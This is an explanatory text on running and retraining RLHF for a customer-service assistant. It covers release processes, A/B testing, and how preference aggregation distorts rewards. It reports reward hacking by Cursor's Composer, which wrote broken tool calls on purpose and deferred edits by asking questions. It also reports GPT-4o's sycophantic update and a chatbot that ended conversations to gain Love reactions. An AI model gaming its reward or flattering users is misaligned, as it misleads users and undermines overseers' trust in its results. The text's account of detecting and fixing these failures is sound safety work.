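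Meta worked in a similar way on *Llama 2* (2023). It collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model, gathering new comparisons on the latest model before each round. Up to the third version, each model learned only from the best answers of the version before it. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added top answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported that this fixed the problem, though it gave no figures. The shop could have the same problem if a round devoted to returns made the assistant worse at recommending pans.

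Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of running repeated rounds of RLHF. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the supervised model each round. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights did not recover once they had overoptimised.

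These models were small and the judge never changed, so the three-round figure may not hold elsewhere. But a full training run costs the shop only about $200, so restarting from the supervised model is an easy precaution. Old comparisons are worth keeping only while the standard behind them still applies (see "When the standard changes over time").

### How Cursor updates Composer

Cursor makes a code editor, and Composer is its model for editing code and running commands on a developer's behalf. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a training loop that can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours:

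1. The editor records how developers respond to the current checkpoint's work. One cycle covers billions of tokens.
2. Data pipelines turn those responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes.
3. The training system calculates how to change all the model's weights and applies the update.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
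5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and its interactions with developers supply the next cycle's data.

Composer also trains in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a developer's computer quite well, but the developer's behavior is much harder to simulate. Training on real use avoids that problem. It works at this speed because most tasks are short, and Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

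The speed also keeps the policy lag described in "The computing system for a training run" close to zero. Jackson and colleagues explain that the reward is noisy, so training needs large batches even when the data comes from the current model. Older data would make learning even harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation.

Regression tests need to resemble real use. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), CursorBench tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. Separate tests cover ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions that the model should answer without editing anything. While training Composer 2, Cursor ran its tests on a fixed copy of the live product, so each test reproduced what users would experience.

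Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a model at the same time, in Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures. The first two are similar to the behaviour that the loop rewards, so they are better evidence that training changed that behaviour than that the code improved.

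### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and sometimes it writes a tool call that doesn't work. At first, Cursor discarded those examples from training, so Composer never received a negative reward for them. As a result, Composer learned to write broken tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose Composer gets a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and succeeds with probability p. An honest attempt then has an average reward of 2p − 1. Examples with broken calls were discarded and had no effect on training, so their reward was effectively 0, which is better than an honest attempt whenever p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this simplified version, a broken call then gets −1, so an honest attempt is never worse. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they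 noticed the problem.

The other reward hack was harder to fix. Composer was not penalised for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the developer clarifying questions. Cursor couldn't just penalise questions, because it wants Composer to ask them when a request is ambiguous. The team saw in its monitoring that Composer was editing code less often, and changed the reward function until the rate was stable.

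The shop would create the same incentive if it rewarded only conversations that the assistant finished by itself. The assistant could then protect its score by sending every difficult customer to support, the habit the team set out to remove.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be noticed. In a simulation, cheating produces a higher score, whereas real users will complain if they can't get their work done. This is only a safeguard if the complaints affect the reward. In the case of the broken tool calls, Cursor's own pipeline discarded the evidence. The safeguard also fails when users enjoy the behaviour, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o.

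### Learning from behaviour instead of comparisons

In Cursor's loop, a developer sees one piece of work and keeps it, changes it or complains. This feedback costs nothing to collect, but it is quite different from a set of comparisons because no one chooses between two answers.

In a comparison, both answers go to the same customer with the same cracked kettle, so the customer's mood and the courier's delay affect both equally. When a customer gives a single answer a thumbs-down, they may be reacting to the late delivery rather than the answer. The usual version of GRPO can't correct for this, because it compares several answers to the same question and a live customer sees only one. The shop could subtract the average rating for each type of question, but a lot of noise would remain.

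Customers also apply their own standards instead of the shop's guidelines, and the same signal can mean opposite things in different products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and treated a reply within ten minutes as a sign that the user was enjoying the conversation. A shop customer may reply that quickly because they are still looking for the return link.

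Nie and colleagues had millions of real conversations to learn from, but the main part of their reward still came from trained annotators' comparisons. They also trained models to predict five kinds of user behaviour, but used only two, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, and only to select training examples. They found the behaviour data noisy even after extensive filtering. Of the eight versions Meta released after the product's launch, seven increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

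Rewarding a reaction directly can produce more of it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction. The paper compared two versions of a chatbot, trained with different weights on this prediction, against a version trained without it, on at least a million prompts each. The chatbot received more Love reactions as the weight increased. But the version with the greatest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to react warmly to a goodbye.

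The closest published case to the shop comes from Keeta, a food delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a customer service model with 31 billion parameters and released six versions between July and October 2026. They decided against using customer satisfaction as a reward because most customers never rate a conversation, and those who do may be rating the food rather than the service.

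Instead, they used a stronger outside model to find failed conversations and work out whether the assistant, a tool or the written policy was at fault. If it was the assistant, they cut the conversation at the first wrong decision and prepared a verified correction. The assistant then wrote its own response at that point, and training moved its word choices towards those of a copy of itself that had been given the correction. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar method that Cursor uses for single mistakes, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. This approach avoids turning a customer's mood into a score, though it is not standard RLHF.

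*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb collects comparisons during normal customer support work. Support staff choose between suggested replies, record whether they used one and why, and flag missing information. Airbnb cut the time between retraining rounds from months to weeks. In a pilot, the helpfulness of the suggestions rose by 8.4% and staff use of them by 4.5%. The shop could adopt this method with little extra staff training because its support staff already know the returns policy.

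### How OpenAI came to withdraw a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early explanation of why the update made the model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

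A small change in the weights on different rewards can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs-up ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer's total reward is 0.13 lower than the honest one's. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.01 higher.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small A/B test suggested that users liked the new model, but such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one had the same weakness as the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the positive results and released the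 update.

OpenAI completed the release by Friday 25 April and monitored it over the weekend. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later account, it also announced changes to its release process. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy, more hands-on testing, and in some cases an early trial with volunteers. It had expected this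 release to be fairly subtle, and concluded that no release is small.

### What the shop needs before it retrains a live assistant

The cases above suggest seven parts, each of which prevents a particular failure:

| Part | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Versioned data, models, prompts and tools | Nobody can tell which change caused a fault, or restore what worked |
| Consent and privacy handling | The assistant learns a customer's address and repeats it to someone else |
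| A fixed evaluation set outside the reward | The test has the same blind spot as the reward |
| Staged release | A fault reaches every customer at once |
| Monitoring of behaviour rates | A bad habit spreads while average ratings look normal |
| Rollback | Customers are stuck with a faulty assistant while the team retrains it |
| A named person who can stop a release | Staff notice a problem, but good numbers overrule them |

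Versioning has to cover more than the model's weights. Keeta's engineers changed the surrounding software between versions, so Jiang and colleagues can't attribute the whole trend in their results to training. They could still compare their model with GPT-5.4, which was serving other customers at the same time, because the changes affected both. The shop should tag every conversation with an identifier for the weights, reward model, prompt and returns policy in use at the time.

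If a customer withdraws consent, the team can use the same records to find which datasets contain the conversation and which models were trained on it. The shop should tell customers that it may use conversations for training, give them an easy way to refuse, and remove names, addresses and order numbers before annotators or the training system receive the text. Keeta's safeguards also include restricted access and audit logs. Meta's chat characters project filtered conversations for privacy before sampling any for training.

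Jiang and colleagues compiled 559 simulated evaluation cases from the current service policy and froze them to test every version on the same set. A refund counted only if the simulated order system had carried it out, whatever the assistant told the customer. The test cases and the failures used for training came from separate sources. The share of conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% (36 cases) in the first version to 1.97% (11 cases) in the sixth.

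One of their experiments shows why a team needs more than one measure to decide whether to release a model. They trained a version with DPO on a few hundred corrections, and only 1.88% of its conversations contained a confirmed fault. But it passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases because it handed customers to a human in its first reply, which also left it little opportunity to make mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the two measures and requiring a new version to match the old one's average, but an improvement in one measure can then hide a decline in the other. Slingshot AI uses a stricter rule for its mental health chatbot, Ash, according to *SAGE* (2026). It first rejects any candidate that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. It then compares how many users come back the next day, and keeps the current version if no candidate beats it. Slingshot optimises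 the chatbot's prompt rather than its weights, but the shop can copy the rule by rejecting any version that gets more deadlines wrong, however polite it is.

Offline tests can't replace a live comparison. Keeta's second version scored better offline than the first, but its satisfaction rate was 8 points below GPT-5.4's, while the first version's was only 4.6 points below. The sixth version's rate was 1.7 points above GPT-5.4's, which could be due to chance.

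Suppose the shop has 400 conversations a day, customers rate 5% of them, and 80% of ratings are positive. If the team gives a new version to 10% of customers for a week, it gets about 14 ratings for the new version and 126 for the old one. The margin of error on the difference is about 22 points, so the team could detect only a very large drop in quality.

Behaviour rates are more useful because the team can measure them in every conversation. If the old assistant sends 20% of customers to support, the team can measure a change in that rate to within about 5 points using the same week of conversations. The team should also track answer length, clarifying questions, apologies and the share of returns answers that contain a link. None of these needs to be part of the reward. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to read some conversations, as the fall in Composer's editing rate was for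 Cursor.

When a release goes wrong, going back to the old version is safer than trying to fix the new one with more training, given that overoptimised policies recovered poorly in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The shop's previous model is small, so the team can keep it loaded and switch back within minutes. The team also needs to restore the old prompt and hold back the ratings customers gave to the withdrawn version. If customers liked being flattered, training on those ratings would make the next version flatter them too.

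Finally, someone needs the authority to reject a new version. At Keeta, an accountable person approves each one. The shop could give this job to the head of customer service, who knows what a good answer looks like and isn't judged on how often the model improves. They should read a sample of conversations before each release and be free to stop it without having to prove that anything is wrong.

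### Five hours, a week or a quarter

The shop could retrain once a quarter, once a week, or as often as Cursor does. The table uses the same assumptions of 400 conversations a day and a 5% rating rate. For each release, annotators compare 300 answers from the new version with answers from the old one, at $3.33 per comparison.

| | Every five hours | Every week | Every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per cycle | 83 | 2,800 | 36,400 |
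| Ratings per cycle | 4 | 140 | 1,820 |
| Releases per quarter | 437 | 13 | 1 |
| Cost of human checks per quarter | $437,000 | $13,000 | $1,000 |
| Main risk | Training on noise, with no time to notice a fault | Starting the next round before the last test is finished | A large change all at once, based on old feedback |

A five-hour cycle is too short for the shop. Four ratings are too few to judge the assistant by, and one angry customer would account for a quarter of them. Cursor's schedule depends on billions of tokens per cycle, while the shop's 83 conversations of 500 tokens each come to about 42,000. Even large organisations can run short of feedback. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) lists limited user feedback among the difficulties with an internal Nvidia assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees.

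The shop could reduce the work in each five-hour cycle by dropping the human checks and relying on automatic tests. But the person responsible for releases couldn't read conversations from four or five new versions a day, and any unnoticed fault would carry over into the next update.

Updating the model every quarter is cheap and gives the team time to test properly, but the model would barely keep up with changes to the shop's returns policy. Each update would also combine three months of changes, so if customers disliked it, the team would struggle to tell which change was responsible.

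A weekly cycle is closer to what the shop needs, although a week is short for both training and a live test. Meta's A/B tests took seven days each, and Keeta's versions each ran for one to two weeks before the reported results. The shop could collect comparisons every week and release at most every two weeks. In the first week, it would train and test a candidate. In the second, it would give the candidate to 10% of customers, then to half if nothing looked wrong. Human checks would cost about $6,500 a quarter. If a candidate did no better than the current version, the team would keep the current one and use the new comparisons in the next round.

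Some evidence arrives later than the results of any of these tests. For example, the shop might refuse a return because the assistant gave the wrong deadline. The team can link refused returns to the conversations that preceded them and add those conversations to its training and test data, even if it has updated the assistant since then. Cursor expects a similar delay as Composer takes on longer tasks and developers check on it less often. Jackson and colleagues think the feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because developers will judge finished work.

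## When people or tasks call for different answers

The kitchen shop has tried to reduce disagreement with clearer guidelines and more labels. Some disagreement will remain because customers want different things, and a good answer about a refund may look different from a good answer about a kettle that won't switch on. A reward model can handle these differences if the prompt shows which kind of answer the customer wants. If the prompt doesn't show this, the reward model still gives each answer a single score, and training resolves the conflict by a rule that nobody at the shop chose.

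### How a 60% majority becomes a 98% habit

Suppose 60% of customers prefer a short answer to the kettle question and 40% prefer a long one, and their messages give no clue which. With enough comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model fits this split with a score difference of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

Nothing has gone wrong yet, since this difference correctly predicts that 60% of customers will choose the short answer. The distortion comes in reinforcement learning, where the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds by e^(difference/β). If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the new odds are

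e^(0.405 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

The assistant now gives the short answer about 98% of the time. It would match the customers' 60/40 split only if β were 1 instead of 0.1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same rule for both RLHF and DPO. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training typically raises the population's preferences to a power between 10 and 100.

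As in the earlier DPO example, a starting model that strongly favors one answer can outweigh the preference for another. If the shop's wordy assistant is initially 100 times as likely to write the long answer as the short one, customers get the short answer only 37% of the time after training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse, where the starting model is so lopsided that training almost entirely discards one side's opinion. This happened in its experiments with two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

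Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the policy close to the starting model and one that rewards variety. With the right weights, the policy's answers split in the same proportions as the population's preferences. In their experiments, a setting between this and ordinary DPO worked best, because quality fell when they weighted variety too heavily. They also point out that exaggerating the majority view is useful when the minority labels are mistakes.

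Matching the 60/40 split in customers' preferences would not help the shop much anyway. If the assistant always writes short answers, 60% of customers get the length they prefer. If it writes short answers 60% of the time at random, that falls to 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Variety is useful when someone wants ideas for a story, but varying the length helps a customer with a broken kettle only if the length is chosen to suit that customer.

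### When majorities go round in a circle

With three styles of answer, the scores can hide a conflict completely. Suppose the shop's customers fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Short | Step-by-step | Chatty |
| One third | Step-by-step | Chatty | Short |
| One third | Chatty | Short | Step-by-step |

Two thirds of customers prefer short answers to step-by-step ones, two thirds prefer step-by-step to chatty, and two thirds prefer chatty to short. Each customer's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no style is the overall favorite. Each style wins half of its comparisons overall, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either style winning in every pair. It would give the same scores if no customer cared about style. Equal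 scores also make the ideal policy the same as the starting policy, so the assistant would stay wordy.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model, however large, can represent majority preferences that contain such a cycle. Elections and polls give a rough idea of how often cycles occur. In data collected for *BallotRank* (2026), 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections had a candidate who would have beaten every other one head to head. Only 74% of 22,309 online polls had such a winner, though a tie can also leave a poll without one. Nobody knows how well either figure applies to chatbot answers.

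Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by dropping the single score. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. In the example, that policy uses each style a third of the time. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang and colleagues prove that existing algorithms for two-player games can find such a policy under certain conditions. This addresses the mathematical problem better than the customer's, because the shop would again be choosing a style at random.

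### Why a reward model behaves like a vote count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who the annotator was. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

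Suppose 60% of customers prefer a very short answer to a medium one and a medium one to a long one. The other 40% like the medium answer best, then the long one, and dislike the very short one. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Against very short | Against medium | Against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
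| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium answer gets the highest score, although 60% of customers would rather have the very short one. This may be a good compromise, since no customer ranks the medium answer last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and the usual complaint that it favours bland ones.

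More worryingly, the result depends on choices the team may not know it has made. The very short answer wins if the team never shows annotators the long one. It also wins if several annotators judge each pair and the team keeps only the majority verdict, because it then beats both of the other answers outright. Halpern and colleagues add that language models often write many near-copies of one answer, and that these extra copies can shift the scores of the other answers.

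Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, the grant decides whether they can afford college, but a chatbot trained on all the users' comparisons learns to leave it out.

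If half of all customers choose the short answer, customers may be split between two strong preferences, or they may all be indifferent and choosing at random. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, however many people are asked, but two from each person can under fairly mild conditions. The shop should therefore record who made each comparison, which takes almost no extra effort.

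In social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every possible case. The theorem doesn't establish that the shop's customers are one of the difficult cases. If nearly everyone prefers the answer with the right deadline, almost any rule will rank it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that reward models do rank answers by average benefit when hidden differences affect every answer in the same way.

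The Borda result applies to an ideal reward model, which has unlimited data and can score each answer independently. A real one must use the same parameters for all answers, and Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which it ranks a pair the wrong way round even though every annotator agreed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless variations and changes as the team collects data. The theory also doesn't determine whose preferences the shop should count.

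### How much people disagree in practice

Datasets usually merge several annotators' labels into one. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the separate labels in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers called a pair divergent if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

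The researchers then read samples of the divergent pairs and noted likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. These were among the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Some of this disagreement probably comes from individual annotators being inconsistent (see "Defining "better" and testing whether annotators can apply it"), and labels from a single sitting can't distinguish that from lasting differences between annotators. But length tops both lists, so the shop's groups that prefer short and long answers are a realistic example.

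Ordinary reward models gave similar score differences to divergent pairs and to pairs on which annotators agreed, even when the researchers trained them on every individual label. AI judges also treated the two kinds of pair alike. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 74% of divergent pairs and 73% of agreed ones. When a request was ambiguous, the judge's scores averaged 8.5 out of 10 for answers that covered several readings and 6.9 for answers that asked for clarification. If the shop relies on an AI judge, it may train the assistant to guess which kettle the customer means instead of asking.

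Experts also disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI's medical answer met a written criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, typically with two physicians each, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. They passed 77% of answers overall. Two physicians passing answers at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians in the study agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

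About 82% of the variation in physicians' verdicts was specific to the particular case. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and which physician was judging accounted for only 2.4%, so differences in strictness were not the main reason for disagreement. Because so few physicians judged each case, nobody can say how much of the case-specific variation came from considered opinion and how much from mistakes.

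When the patient's question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high as for questions without any uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself hardly changed the odds. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding it won't produce a consensus. But the shop can easily supply it, and annotators who judge a refund answer should at least know when the customer bought the kettle.

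Researchers have put the most effort into studying differences between countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had picked to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within each country. This spread is partly noise, since each person's position is estimated from a small number of choices, but it is a good reason not to treat everyone in a country as wanting the same answers.

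The same researchers asked 21 language models to answer the prompts. In English, nearly all the answers fell in one corner of the map of values, which covered only 41% of people's positions. If people can compare only secular answers, their choices can't show that they would prefer a religious one. A traditional answer appeared in only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way, but in 60% of sets when the researchers asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat their originals on the target value in roughly 70% to 90% of contests, compared with close to 50% for models trained on ordinary samples. An AI judge both labelled the training data and scored these contests, so the figures show that the varied answers made the preferences learnable, but are weaker evidence that people would be satisfied.

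The shop has to watch for the same problem because its assistant writes long answers. Two samples will usually both be long, so comparing them won't show whether anyone wants a short one. The team should ask the assistant for one long answer and one short one.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the five countries, with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. Generating comparisons is cheaper. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned answers from a long-running international survey of values into about 500,000 synthetic preference examples for 20 countries. Training on these examples reduced the error in matching a country's values by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan found the resulting answers more representative of their country.

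### Training on billing questions and testing on technical ones

The shop can use comparisons it already has to test whether two kinds of question share a standard. It takes 4,000 comparisons of answers about billing (charges and refunds) and 4,000 about technical problems. It trains one reward model on each set, and a third on 2,000 comparisons from each so that all three see the same amount of data. It then tests all three on 500 held-out comparisons of each kind.

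The team should first check that each reward model works on its own kind of question. If the billing model scores only 53% on billing, it has learned too little for its score on technical questions to mean anything. Suppose both models reach about 70% on their own kind. With 500 test comparisons, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a score between 46% and 54% on the other kind is indistinguishable from guessing.

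| Accuracy on the other kind | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| About 67% | The two kinds share most of a standard | Pool the data |
| About 50% | They share little, or agreements and conflicts cancel out | Pool only if the pooled model does well on both kinds |
| About 38% | They reward opposite things | Find the conflict and make it visible in the prompt, or separate the scores |

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran essentially this test on Anthropic's dataset. Half of the labels record which answer is more helpful, and the other half record which is less harmful. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half was right on 72.6% of helpfulness comparisons. On the same comparisons, a model trained on the harmlessness half scored 49.5%, no better than guessing. A model trained on both halves scored 68.2%, so adding the harmlessness data made it worse at judging helpfulness, even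 though it had twice as many comparisons.

A reward model that scores well below 50% has learned a real pattern, but one that usually leads it to the wrong choice. If it is right 38% of the time, reversing its choices would make it right 62% of the time. Perhaps billing customers want a decision straight away, while technical customers prefer the assistant to ask a question before it suggests a repair.

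Pooling can then erase the useful part of both standards. Suppose an answer with a clarifying question wins 70% of technical comparisons and 30% of billing ones. It wins 50% of the pooled comparisons, so a reward model that doesn't separate the two kinds neither rewards nor penalises the question. Suppose also that the longer answer wins 55% of comparisons in both. Pooling preserves that small advantage as a score difference of 0.20, and with β at 0.1, the policy ends up favouring longer answers by about 7 to 1. It doesn't learn when to ask a clarifying question, even though that affects customers' choices more than length does.

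A reward model reads the prompt, so with enough data it could learn one rule for refunds and another for repairs. But reward models tend to learn early to favor longer answers, as in the experiments with forum votes, and a rule that depends on the type of question takes more examples to learn. The team should therefore repeat the test on pairs of answers of similar length. If accuracy on the other kind of question falls from 67% to 50%, which is chance, then a preference for longer answers was almost all that the two kinds had in common.

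Results should stay separate for each kind of question, because averages can hide large errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, one of which prefers an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall average of 50%.

### What each remedy needs and what it has achieved

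Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims that people often confuse: presenting the range of views, following a stated preference, and reproducing how common each view is. The shop mostly needs the assistant to follow a stated preference, since a customer wants one usable answer. The remedies below serve that aim to different degrees, but they were tested in different ways, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which works best.

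| Remedy | Data needed | Measured result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | Enough comparisons for every segment | 72.6% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for a pooled model | Siththaranjan and colleagues |
| Stated criteria or rubrics | Written criteria, with few or no new comparisons | Answers written to a person's criteria scored 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on them, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 for answers written to avoid them | *Personalized RewardBench* |
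| Several scores with explicit weights | Labels for each quality, and somebody to set the weights | Preferred an unsafe answer in 52% of cases when trained on helpfulness, 4% on harmlessness and 25% on both; weighted scores not tested | Siththaranjan and colleagues |
| A model of the spread of opinion | Ordinary comparisons, ideally with several labels per pair | Preference for unsafe answers fell from 25% to 13%, and helpfulness accuracy from 68.2% to 66.2% | Siththaranjan and colleagues |
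| Personal reward models | Several comparisons from each person | 49% to 68% accuracy, compared with 72% to 76% for the best general model | *Personalized RewardBench* |

Training a separate reward model for each segment is the most obvious choice, but it uses up data fastest. If the shop divides 20,000 comparisons among ten segments and shares nothing between them, each model gets 2,000. In one experiment, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. At the shop's rate of slips, 2,000 labels are only about as useful as 1,200 clean ones. Real segments also differ in size. If two of them supply 60% of the comparisons, the other eight average 1,000 each. Separate models would be reasonable for two segments with 10,000 comparisons each, if the transfer test shows a real conflict between them.

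Stating the criteria in the prompt gives the reward model context that would otherwise be hidden. The shop could put two buttons under the chat box, "short answer" and "more detail", and add the customer's choice to the prompt. Annotators would see the choice too, so one reward model could learn both rules from the same dataset. For the 60/40 split, this could in principle give nearly everyone the length they want, while the best single rule satisfies 60%.

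People can still disagree about whether an answer meets a given criterion. In the HealthBench data, the choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The high scores in the table are also partly due to the procedure, because people checked the answers and had a model rewrite 156 of the 2,830 pairs after the first round.

When each quality has its own score, the team can see the trade-off and change it. Suppose a short answer scores 1.0 for accuracy, 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for detail, and a long one scores 1.0, 0.3 and 0.7. For billing questions, the shop sets the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the short answer wins by 0.89 to 0.76. For technical questions, it swaps the weights on brevity and detail, and the long answer wins by 0.84 to 0.75. The team has to know which quality each label describes, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out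 is often missing information. The team also needs a defensible reason for each weight. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o followed a change in the balance between reward signals.

Models of the spread of opinion, often called distributional reward models, give each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the version with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, the predicted chance that answer A beats answer B is

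Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the area under a bell curve up to that point. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, A wins only 64% of the time, and the reward model has marked the pair as divisive. Training can then favour answers whose low-end scores are still acceptable, which is how Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced the preference for unsafe answers.

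Distributional reward models detect disagreement better than ordinary ones, but not well. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a reward model rated a pair of answers that drew strong disagreement as more divisive than a pair that drew agreement. Guessing would score 50%. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 44% to 49%, and the researchers' distributional models scored 58% to 65%. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each step on a rating scale, so it can represent a split between people who love an answer and people who hate it. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but its benchmarks test whether the model picks the right winner, not whether it detects a split. Even when a model does detect one, the team training it must still decide how to handle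 it.

Personal reward models did poorly in the table partly because the benchmark has only one question per user, and several of the methods need more. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few shared components of taste and estimate each person's mixture from a handful of choices. A customer who contacts the shop twice a year will never supply even that many, so the two buttons are a better source of information. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

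### When checks, examples or instructions work better

Some questions have an answer that doesn't depend on taste. The shop's deadline for returns is 30 days, even if 60% of customers would prefer 60 days. The shop should use its automatic checks for such facts and keep preferences about them out of the reward model.

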